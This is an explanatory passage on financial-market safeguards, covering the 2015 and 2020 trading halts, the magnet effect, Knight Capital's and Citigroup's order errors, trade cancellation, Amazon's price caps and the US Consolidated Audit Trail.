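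### 24 August 2015: when pauses left prices missing

On Monday 24 August 2015, the index did not have current prices. The E-mini had fallen to its 5% limit before the stock market opened, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35.

Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints a summary of SEC staff findings. The NYSE opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices, even though the shares were trading on other exchanges. The published index therefore fell by no more than 5.2%. The E-mini fell by as much as 7% and SPY by as much as 7.8%, but the market-wide halt never triggered.

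The single-share rule paused trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause.

Missing share prices make a fund hard to value. Suppose a fund holds shares in ten companies, with equal value in each. Six of the shares are trading and have fallen 6%, and the other four haven't opened. If those four have fallen between 0% and 20%, the fund has lost between 3.6% and 11.6%. A firm that normally posts offers to buy and sell the fund will quote much lower buying prices to be safe, or stop quoting. It also can't easily protect itself by trading the four shares that haven't opened.

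This can't explain everything that went wrong. Nadig (2015) pointed out in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 fell just as far below the value of the shares it held as one of the S&P 500 funds did. None of the Nasdaq 100 companies was listed on the NYSE, and Nasdaq had opened trading in their shares on time.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compared three funds that track the S&P 500 and so faced the same missing prices. SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the futures price, and the gap between their buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size. The third, from iShares, drifted far from the futures price. The single-share rule paused trading in it twice, and between the pauses its gap reached more than 250 times the average. The pauses may have discouraged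 the firms that normally trade the fund from trading, but the first pause happened because the price was already moving wildly.

Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, examined which funds were most likely to pause. The quarter of funds with the biggest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The same comparison gave a ratio of five for the drop in offers waiting in the order book. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund normally followed the US share market, with a ratio of 21. This fits a rush to leave the market by selling funds while the firms that might have bought them were holding back.

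The pauses also hindered the recovery. Nadig notes that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. At the time, the band for heavily traded funds just after the opening was 10% either way. If a fund worth $95 reopened at $80 because few buyers took part in the auction, it could rise only to $88 before risking another pause. One fund paused 11 times that day.

The index provider has since begun calculating the S&P 500 from prices on all exchanges, so a late opening on one of them no longer leaves Friday's price in the index. When a share or fund has no opening trade, the exchanges now use the previous close as its first reference price. They had used the midpoint between the opening offers to buy and to sell. With an offer to buy at $60 and an offer to sell at $100, for example, the reference price was $80, though nobody had offered to trade at that price. Hughes, in *The Effect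 of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses became more than 75% less frequent after this change, which suggests that bad reference prices had caused many of the earlier ones.

### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide halt got its first real test under the 2012 thresholds when fear of Covid-19 sent share prices down in March 2020. It triggered on four days:

| Date | Start of halt | S&P 500's lowest point | S&P 500 at the close |
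|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The mechanics of the halts worked. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds each time, and every S&P 500 company was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Staff from the exchanges and regulators were on a conference call before the index had fallen 7%.

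The problems occurred in the markets linked to shares. Some options exchanges reacted late, and the exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades. The futures exchange didn't receive the stock exchanges' automatic messages, so its staff manually stopped trading once they heard about the halt on the call. That took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in total during these delays.

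The Working Group concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended and that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without harming it. Its members were judging their own rule, and the advisers came from firms that trade under it, such as Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Virtu. The group's main evidence for a calming effect was that quoted prices were less volatile after trading reopened. It concluded that volatility had fallen close to its January 2020 level, but in its own data this was true only of funds. Volatility in shares fell to about the level of the other turbulent days that spring.

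The SEC was more cautious when it made the rule permanent. It agreed that the halts had worked as designed and done no apparent harm, but it found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little earlier trading for comparison. Share prices are usually most volatile at the start of the day and then settle, with or without a halt. In some shares, volatility seemed to rise after trading reopened.

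Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubted that the market had needed the halts at all. He said in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that there were no obvious signs of a malfunction as the index's fall approached 7%. Investors had good reason to sell, because the pandemic was going to hurt companies. The four halts are good evidence that separate exchanges can stop and restart together, but much weaker evidence of how well a halt would end a crash caused by trading programs reacting to each other.

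Exchanges ran the reopening auctions differently. On NYSE Arca and one of Cboe's exchanges, an auction stayed open longer if the price was going to be too far from the reference price. Nasdaq had no such rule. Funds on the first two exchanges were less likely than those on Nasdaq to hit a single-share pause in the half hour after reopening. The rule may not be the cause, because the exchanges list different funds, but Nasdaq has since adopted a similar one.

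March 2020 also exposed a mismatch between the overnight limit on futures and the first halt threshold for shares. The E-mini could fall by no more than 5% overnight, and it hit that limit before each of the first three halts. Traders then couldn't tell from the futures price whether shares would open down 5% or 10%. In October 2020 the futures exchange widened the overnight limit to 7%, the same as the first threshold for shares. It also began reopening its share-index futures five minutes before the end of a market-wide halt, so that the auctions for shares have a recent price to go by.

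### The magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and abolished it soon after it tripped on two of its first four days. Its thresholds were falls of 5% and 7%. Advisers to the SEC wrote later that year that selling had intensified as the fall neared 7%, because people were hurrying to trade before the market closed. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and that prices took longer to reflect new information.

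The two thresholds were similar to those that closed the US market early one day in October 1997, at falls of about 4.5% and 7%. People suspected then, too, that having the thresholds so close together had added to the selling.

The magnet effect is the tendency of an approaching halt to speed up the selling it is meant to stop. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains it by modeling a market with a circuit breaker and an otherwise identical market without one. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever news comes in, so holding shares is riskier. Some sell beforehand, and the price has to fall further to attract people willing to hold shares through the halt.

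As a rough illustration, suppose an investor expects to lose an extra 2% if a halt stops them from selling. If the chance of a halt is 5%, it is worth accepting a price up to 0.1% lower to sell now, and this rises to 1% if the chance is 50%. The sale pushes the price closer to the threshold. That makes a halt more likely and gives other investors more reason to sell, so the circuit breaker itself adds a feedback loop.

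Real halts are too rare to test this properly, so Chen and colleagues measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold, using E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the distance shrank, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. Volatility also rose faster close to the threshold.

All of this matches the model, but a market nears a threshold only after a large fall, and falling markets tend to be volatile anyway. Comparing steep falls before and after 3:25 p.m., when the first two thresholds stop applying, would help separate the two explanations, but such falls are rare.

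The Working Group came to the opposite conclusion about the 7% and 13% thresholds. It noted that the S&P 500 fell by 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and by 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. After each of the four halts, the index also fell further, to a level unrelated to either threshold.

That last point, about where prices settle after reaching a threshold, has little to do with the magnet effect, which concerns how fast they fall on the way there. The index had fallen by 6% on only five days since the single-share bands came in, and on four of those it reached 7%. A magnet effect could explain that, but the pandemic could too. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, too soon to observe its approach. It fell to the threshold slowly only on 18 March, over about two hours, and the group saw no sudden drop at the end.

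Studies of limits on single shares also disagree. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those limits became six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the threshold for a market-wide halt. This suggests that one safeguard can worsen another's side effects, but the sample is too small to show how common this is. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that price limits calm trading.

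The evidence for some magnet effect seems stronger than the evidence against it, mainly because Chen and colleagues used seven years of trading and the Working Group had five days. The size of the effect is uncertain and probably depends on the circuit breaker's design. Chen recommends wider thresholds for volatile markets. China set a tighter threshold than the US, though its market was more volatile.

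Chen also advises regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading, since a large fall can be orderly. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* uses a mathematical model to argue that halts triggered by a set level of volatility would pull the price towards the threshold less than halts triggered by a set price. But a more complicated trigger would be harder to follow, and members of the Working Group valued the existing rule because everybody could see how close the market was to a halt and knew what would happen next.

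### Rehearsing a halt

No trading firm can test its programs against everybody else's, but US exchanges and firms do rehearse stopping and restarting together. The data processors run four tests a year, in which they send out simulated messages announcing a steep fall in the index. Under the 2022 order, the NYSE has to take part in every industry-wide test, and its designated member firms have to take part in at least one each year. Each of those firms must confirm that it could, or at least tried to, do four things:

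- receive and process the halt messages
- receive and process the messages to resume trading
- process the market data that relate to the halt
- send orders after the halt in its usual way

A firm whose systems couldn't handle one of the messages has to report which one and, if it knows, why.

Even preparing for these tests has uncovered problems that no exchange would have found alone. In 2019 the exchanges rehearsed the morning after a 20% fall, when trading would resume after an early close. They discovered that they had planned to reopen in different ways, and that one data processor would have rejected the listing exchanges' closing prices on the day of the fall because its software didn't accept trade reports from those exchanges during a halt. Both problems were fixed in March 2020, and the exchanges successfully tested the new opening procedure in September.

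These rehearsals cover messages and procedures, but not how frightened traders behave. Nobody loses money in a simulated 7% fall, so it can't show whether programs would sell faster as a halt approached or whether buyers would return for the auction.

The tests also missed some practical problems. Despite years of testing, when the first real halt came in March 2020, some firms were unsure how the various exchanges handled orders during it, and options trades still went through. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt. The Working Group thought practice may have helped, as may the fact that every share had already been trading that day.

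The exchanges must now also send the SEC a report within six months of any market-wide halt, and review the rule whenever the market falls by more than 5%. Such reviews might have caught the outdated thresholds of the 1990s before they triggered an early market close.

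## Limits on each participant, testing, and cancelling bad trades

A trading halt stops everybody, including firms whose programs are working well. Other controls apply to one participant at a time and are meant to block bad orders before they reach the market. If they fail, exchanges can still cancel some of the resulting trades.

### What a broker must check

The main US rule of this kind is the Market Access Rule, which the SEC proposed before the 2010 crash and adopted that November. As the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) sets out, it applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that let customers send orders through their connection. The broker must have automatic checks that block three kinds of order:

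- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders
- orders that would break trading regulations

Suppose a customer with a limit of $10 million owns shares worth $6 million, has $3 million of buy orders waiting, and then orders another $2 million. If all the orders are filled, the customer will own $11 million of shares, so the broker should reject the new order. If the check left out the waiting orders, the total would be only $8 million and the broker would accept it.

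The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million because of an old piece of software. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

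The software, called Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter made it stop once the order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the signal reached that server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, the program kept sending orders long after the customers' orders had been filled.

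Knight received 212 customer orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After 45 minutes, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

The checks in the Market Access Rule would have caught this early. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $100 million would have triggered after about 40 seconds. Knight had put a $2 million limit on the account where the shares accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to any system that could block orders. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was busy.

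The rule had first taken effect more than a year earlier, in July 2011. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them sufficient, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They hadn't considered what would happen if the program that sent orders went wrong. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market, and the firm had fixed only that particular problem.

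Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC. Its trading loss was much larger, which suggests that firms already have a strong financial reason to prevent such accidents, but Knight still failed to prevent this one.

### Kill switches

A kill switch stops one participant's algorithms while the rest of the market keeps trading. Knight had an automatic kill switch that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their losses or gains passed a limit. It had none for the program that failed, and no instructions for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system.

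Knight's technicians therefore tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled", but the firm had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them.

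Under EU rules that took effect in 2018, a trading firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once in an emergency. Exchanges must be able to cancel a firm's orders too, which helps if the firm's own systems have stopped responding.

Stopping a firm from trading may leave it with large positions that it can't sell, and a broker's customers may lose their access to the market. A switch that a person has to press may also be too slow, since the steepest part of the E-mini's fall in 2010 was over within five minutes.

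Somebody also has to know which program to stop. When two booksellers' pricing programs are caught in a loop, stopping either one ends it. In a market with thousands of programs, stopping the wrong ones can make matters worse. During the 2010 flash crash, for example, switching off the high-frequency traders would have removed buyers as well as sellers.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had many more checks than Knight, and they stopped most of a very large mistaken order. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European stocks but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

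The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, explains why the trader didn't notice. One field on the screen normally showed the value of the basket, but its price feed was down that morning and the system used −1 as the price of a unit. The field therefore showed −58 million, and the trader, who expected to see 58 million, clicked "Execute". Other fields showed the correct value.

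The order then went through several layers of checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks, which a trader can't override | Held back 65 of the 349 orders |
| Soft blocks, which a trader can override | The trader overrode all of them |
| Hard block on the value of the whole basket | London had none, though New York had had one for nine years |
| Automatic suspensions in the selling algorithm | Suspended 242 of the remaining 284 orders, worth $163 billion |
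| Alerts to staff about 284 oversized orders | The person on duty did not pass them on |
| A second monitoring team | Its system hid 226 of 234 suspension alerts |

The soft blocks failed partly because of how the system displayed them. It put 711 warnings in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the window without scrolling. A warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list. Because the price feed was missing, this warning showed only that the system could not find the basket's value.

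According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, the hard blocks stopped $255 billion and the other $189 billion went to the selling algorithm. The Prudential Regulation Authority puts the amount that went to the algorithm at $196 billion. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader found the mistake and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after the selling began. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. The second monitoring team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had solved it.

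The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. Its checks had kept more than 99% of the mistaken order out of the market, but the rest was still large, and prices fell visibly as it went through. A single hard block on the value of the basket would have stopped the whole order.

Limits can also cause trouble, as an earlier mistake at the same firm shows. In May 2018, Citigroup wanted to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client in a closing auction, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each was worth more than €20 million. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the auction. They didn't notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase drove up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

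### Why these limits rarely catch an interaction failure

Knight's program did not work as intended, and Knight could have found the fault by testing that program alone. Citigroup's trouble began with a typing error. Neither case was an interaction failure. In both, the orders were wrong by the firm's own standards, so a check inside the firm could detect them.

In an interaction failure, each firm's orders can look normal. Suppose 200 firms each have a limit of $50 million, and a falling price leads each to sell $20 million of shares. Together they sell $4 billion, though each has used less than half of its limit. A broker can't see the total because it sees only its own customers' orders.

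The Market Access Rule would not have stopped the large E-mini sale of 6 May 2010 either. It covers shares and other securities, and futures come under a different regulator. Even an equivalent rule for futures would probably have allowed the sale, because the fund intended to make it, could afford it and split it into small orders.

Limits cap how much each participant can add to a crash. They don't change the loop gain until a participant reaches its limit. After that, the participant stops adding to the loop. Lower limits would therefore contain a crash sooner, but they would also restrict more ordinary trading, including purchases by the firms whose buying could end the crash.

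One of Citigroup's checks could help in an interaction failure because it responded to the market, suspending an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. This stops a program from continuing to sell into a collapsing market, whoever started the collapse. But Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the pandemic in March 2020 and still hadn't reviewed it by 2 May 2022, when the check suspended only eight orders. The same kind of check can do harm if it stops buyers, as it did in 2010 when many firms' automatic pauses removed their bids at about the same time.

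### What firms have to test

British and EU rules require firms to test their trading algorithms before using them. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to test their risk controls as well, and to repeat the checks periodically.

The EU rules are more detailed. A firm must test that its algorithm behaves as intended, follows the exchange's rules, keeps working in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading. It must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months. Exchanges must offer a place to test, either a simulation that imitates the real market as closely as possible, including disorderly conditions, or a set of made-up shares that firms can trade without consequences.

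These requirements don't make competitors test their current algorithms together. A firm can meet them with simulated opponents, which may not react as its real competitors would. Trading firms also have a good reason to avoid joint tests, since competitors could learn from watching their algorithms.

Even one firm's systems can be hard to test together. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. Testing the whole chain with the price feed off might have revealed the misleading −58 million and the useless warning about the size of the basket. Citigroup owned every system in the chain, so the regulator could reasonably expect it to run that test.

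### The ban on stub quotes

After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges banned stub quotes, which had made the one-cent trades possible. Since that ban took effect in December 2010, firms required to post offers have had to keep them near the current price. The original limit was 8% for most large shares, and wider for smaller shares and around the opening and close.

If the highest bid for a share is $40, such a firm must therefore bid at least $36.80. This prevents a sale at one cent to a placeholder bid, whichever programs caused the selling.

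But the ban doesn't create many buyers, because a firm could meet its duty with a bid for only 100 shares. If somebody sells it those shares at $36.80 and no other bids remain, its next bid can be 8% lower, at $33.86. Price bands for individual stocks, introduced later, set a hard limit on how far the price could fall this way, at least for a few minutes at a time.

### Cancelling trades

Exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, which mainly means trades at prices far from the market price just before. After the 2010 crash, they cancelled trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price. They chose the 60% threshold afterwards, so nobody could have known during the crash which trades would stand.

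The cut-off also led to very different outcomes for similar investors. Suppose two people each owned a share worth $40 at 2:40. One sold at $16, exactly 60% lower, and got the share back, while the other sold at $16.40, 59% lower, and lost $23.60.

Any cut-off creates some unfairness of this kind, but exchanges can at least announce the cut-off in advance. In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds. For example, exchanges cancel trades at least 30% away from the reference price when an event affects more than 20 stocks, and trades at least 10% away when it affects between five and 20.

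Knight's accident tested the new rule two years later. Cancelling all of its trades would have saved the firm, but most of the prices had not moved far enough to qualify. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight had to bear the loss on the others, but the firms that had traded with it gained some certainty.

That certainty matters because a crashing market needs buyers, and fewer people will bid if exchanges often cancel purchases at very low prices. But if exchanges never cancelled trades, an investor with a badly placed stop-loss order could lose nearly everything, even though neither the buyer nor the exchange made a mistake. A high threshold announced beforehand seems a reasonable compromise.

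An advantage of cancelling trades over checking each order is that the exchange needs to know only the price, so it can reverse some of the damage from an interaction failure without working out who caused it. But cancellation works only where somebody can reverse the transaction. The British sellers whose goods sold for a penny in 2014 could not cancel the orders they had already shipped.

### Price limits in online shops

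Amazon now has several controls that could have kept the textbook's price from reaching $23 million. One is in its free repricing tool, described in Amazon's *Automate pricing*. Sellers set a minimum price for each product and can also set a maximum. If they don't set a maximum, the tool keeps their prices from going significantly above recent prices. Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?* adds that these include prices outside Amazon.

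Many sellers use other companies' tools, so Amazon also checks the prices themselves. In a notice to sellers, Amazon says it flags potential pricing errors and may deactivate the listing in serious cases. A message posted by Seller_wM0nLLkM8WJfx in *What does this mean?* gives three examples of an error: a price below the seller's minimum, above the seller's maximum, or significantly higher than recent prices on or off Amazon.

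Even if neither seller had set a maximum price in 2011, Amazon's own check would almost certainly have caught a textbook priced in the millions. How early depends on how Amazon defines a recent price, and it does not publish the formula. If the limit were 1.5 times the previous day's price, the spiral would never have reached it, because the price rose only 27% a day. If the limit were twice the average price over the previous 60 days, a book that had long cost $135 would have reached it within four days, at no more than about $350. A slow-moving or outside reference price works better because the spiral changes it little or not at all.

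Such checks also produce false alarms. In comments under the notice, one seller complained that Amazon had deactivated a listing for a hard-to-find, out-of-print book although other sellers were charging more for copies in worse condition. Another wrote that Amazon had flagged a $1 trading card as too expensive. These complaints don't show how common the errors are, but rare books are difficult to check because they have few recent sales to compare and a high price may be correct.

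Amazon also has a commercial interest in the limits, because it competes with the sellers whose prices it checks. The Bundeskartellamt (2025), Germany's competition authority, found that Amazon set changing price caps based on current and past offers on its site and elsewhere. Amazon removed offers it classed as pricing errors and made offers it considered too high harder to find. In the authority's preliminary view, sellers could not tell how Amazon set the caps, and the caps often left them unable to cover their costs. The authority also worried that Amazon could use the caps to coordinate prices across the whole marketplace.

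The authority has since banned the caps in Germany and ordered Amazon to pay back about €59 million, as Retail Systems' *German regulator bans Amazon price controls and orders €59m repayment* reports. The ban has narrow exceptions, including one for excessive prices, so Amazon should still be able to stop a runaway textbook price. *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 26 January 2027.

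## Monitoring across the whole market

An exchange can halt trading or cancel bad trades without knowing why prices collapsed, but regulators need to know the cause before they can improve the rules. After the crash of 6 May 2010, which disrupted markets for less than an hour, regulators took almost five months to find the cause. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that staff of the CFTC and SEC published preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September.

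CFTC and SEC staff spent much of that time collecting data. They had to assemble millions of trades in thousands of products, and they complained that the process for recording and collecting the data was neither standardised nor fully automated. The futures market was easier to examine because all E-minis trade on one exchange. On 11 May, five days after the crash, the CFTC's chairman told Congress about the large seller in that market.

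For shares, the staff still had mostly hypotheses a week later. They had found that short sales, which are sales of borrowed shares, made up about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 p.m. and about 90% in the next five minutes. But they couldn't yet tell whether stop-loss orders had set off a chain reaction in individual shares.

### Why records of trades were not enough

For decades, US regulators got much of their data by sending brokers questionnaires on blue paper. The electronic version is still called the blue sheets. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), brokers answer these requests within ten business days and report only completed trades.

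That leaves out much of what happens in a crash. Suppose 20 firms each cancel an offer to buy 500 shares at about $40, and an investor then sells 100 shares at $30. The blue sheets show the sale but not the cancellation of offers to buy 10,000 shares, which is why the price was so low.

Some exchanges and FINRA kept fuller records that included orders, but each record covered only part of the market. To combine them, investigators had to convert the data to a common format and match each order in one record with the same order in another. Sometimes the two records shared no detail that a computer could use to match the orders.

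### How the audit trail follows an order

The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, records who sent which order when for US shares and share options, on all exchanges and at all brokers. Firms report when they receive an order, pass it on, change it, cancel it or carry it out. Here is an invented example, in which a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares:

| Reported by | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Receives the customer's order | A1 |
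| Broker A | Sends the order to broker B | A1, sent as R7 |
| Broker B | Receives the order | R7, now B4 |
| Broker B | Sends 600 shares of it to an exchange | B4, sent as R9 |
| Exchange | Receives the order for 600 shares | R9, now X2 |
| Exchange | Buys 450 shares and cancels the rest at B's request | X2 |

FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, finds R7 in both brokers' reports and R9 in the reports of broker B and the exchange. It joins the six events into a chain and gives it a single number. If broker B reports R7 as R8, the chain breaks, and FINRA CAT asks for a correction. Some trading firms want to stop reporting orders that the exchange already reports. That would save money, but comparing the two reports also helps find mistakes.

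The database also gives each customer a number. The broker converts the customer's social security or tax number into a code, and an isolated part of the database converts that code again. The same customer should get the same number at every broker, so regulators can add up that customer's trading. For example, anyone who trades at least $20 million of shares in a day must register with the SEC as a large trader. A person who trades $12 million through each of two brokers passes that threshold, but neither broker can tell. The numbers are less reliable for foreign customers, who may use different identity documents at different brokers.

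### Clocks and deadlines

To reconstruct a crash, investigators need to know who acted first, so firms' clocks have to agree. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes proposed federal rules that would keep most firms' clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Clocks used only for manual orders could be off by up to a second. FINRA's Rule 6820 already sets the same tolerances for brokers.

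Suppose a broker's clock is 40 milliseconds fast, and an order takes 5 milliseconds to reach an exchange whose clock is right. The records will show the order arriving 35 milliseconds before the broker sent it. Investigators can still work out the true sequence from the labels, because an order can't arrive before the broker sends it.

Labels don't help with two firms that never deal with each other directly. If both cancel their offers in a falling market, investigators may want to know whether one firm's program reacted to the other's. When both cancellations reach the same exchange, its clock shows which arrived first. But the rules allow each firm's own clock to be up to 50 milliseconds fast or slow, so the two clocks can be 100 milliseconds apart. A trading program can react many times in that interval, so the firms' records may not show which program decided first.

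The audit trail is also slow. Firms have until 8 a.m. on the first trading day after a trade to report it, and until 8 a.m. on the third to correct mistakes. Regulators get the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second trading day and the corrected, linked version by 8 a.m. on the sixth. If the system had existed in 2010, regulators would have had raw data on the crash by Monday 10 May and linked data by Friday 14 May, four days before their preliminary report came out. They also would have been spared most of the work of collecting the data.

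Market-wide monitoring would not have settled the arguments about what caused the 2010 flash crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had a complete audit trail of the E-mini market, but researchers still disagree about how much the big sale and the high-frequency traders contributed.

### From a 2012 rule to full operation in 2024

The SEC proposed the audit trail on 26 May 2010 (Uyeda, 2023), only 20 days after the crash, so drafting must have begun before the crash. In July 2012 the SEC adopted the rule, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build the system together. It approved their plan in November 2016 and in April 2020 allowed brokers to start reporting in five phases. In July 2024, 14 years after the proposal, the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the system was complete.

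By then it was far bigger and more expensive than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million, more than four times as much. The plan assumed 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. Much of the growth came from share options, where the number of price quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

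The SEC and the exchanges have since cut the budget to about $156 million for 2026, or roughly a dollar per million records at 2024 volumes. They saved money partly by relaxing deadlines and storing less data. An SEC order of March 2026 lets the exchanges delete options market makers' quotes after six months and all other data after three years.

Three years is short compared with how long the inquiries into the 2010 crash took. The US government charged Navinder Sarao almost five years after the crash, and Kirilenko and colleagues published the journal version of their analysis in 2017. Investigators can save the data only if they realise in time that they will need it.

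### Names, addresses and who may look

Under the original plan, the database would have held customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Anyone who broke in could have learned what millions of people owned and how they traded. The American Securities Association, a trade group for financial firms, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", as Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. The association also argues that collecting such data on people who aren't suspected of wrongdoing violates the constitutional right to privacy.

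The SEC has gradually made concessions on the collection of personal data. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans, and in January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal details already in the database.

The customer numbers remain, so regulators can still follow one person's trades, but they have to ask the broker who the person is. In December 2025 the exchanges asked for comments on abolishing the customer numbers too, although the New York Stock Exchange had told the SEC in July that it needed them for its work as a regulator. Without the numbers, regulators would also send brokers more requests for data, which would reduce the savings.

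Only the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA have access to the database, and only for regulatory work. A trading firm can't use it to find out whether its program and a competitor's are driving each other's prices.

### Court rulings and the SEC's plan to take over

Most of the legal fight has been about money. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the plan, arguing that the SEC should have justified an arrangement in which brokers might bear the whole cost, according to the Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court in Atlanta.

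The court struck down the funding plan on 25 July 2025. It found the SEC's approach unreasonable and its analysis outdated, according to the law firm Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* The ruling left the audit trail itself intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The court also put its decision on hold to give the SEC time for a new economic analysis, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Wins Case Over SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025). The exchanges then kept the system running with reserves they had collected under the rejected plan.

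In March 2026, the SEC approved a replacement in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). For each trade, the exchanges and FINRA pay a third of the fee, the buyer's broker a third and the seller's broker a third. The exchanges may not charge their members a special fee to recover their third, but they can still try to recover it through general fees. The same two challengers went back to court eight days later, and the *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supports them.

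Brokers have also objected to how the exchanges run the system. Brokers pay two thirds of the fees but have no vote on the committee in charge. Each exchange has one vote, even when one company owns several, and FINRA has complained that four exchange groups held 21 of the 27 votes.

In August 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, announced that the agency would rescind the 2012 rule (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). The formal proposal followed on 20 November. Randall reports that the SEC would own and run the system with money from Congress, and that exchanges and brokers would keep reporting much the same data. Legis1 lists Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and FINRA among the supporters of funding from Congress. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the 2012 rule stays in force until the SEC adopts a final one.

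The change would affect who controls the budget more than who pays in the end. By law, the SEC collects fees from the exchanges to offset the money Congress gives it. The exchanges pass these fees on to their members, who pass them on to their customers.

### Recording a crash and warning of one

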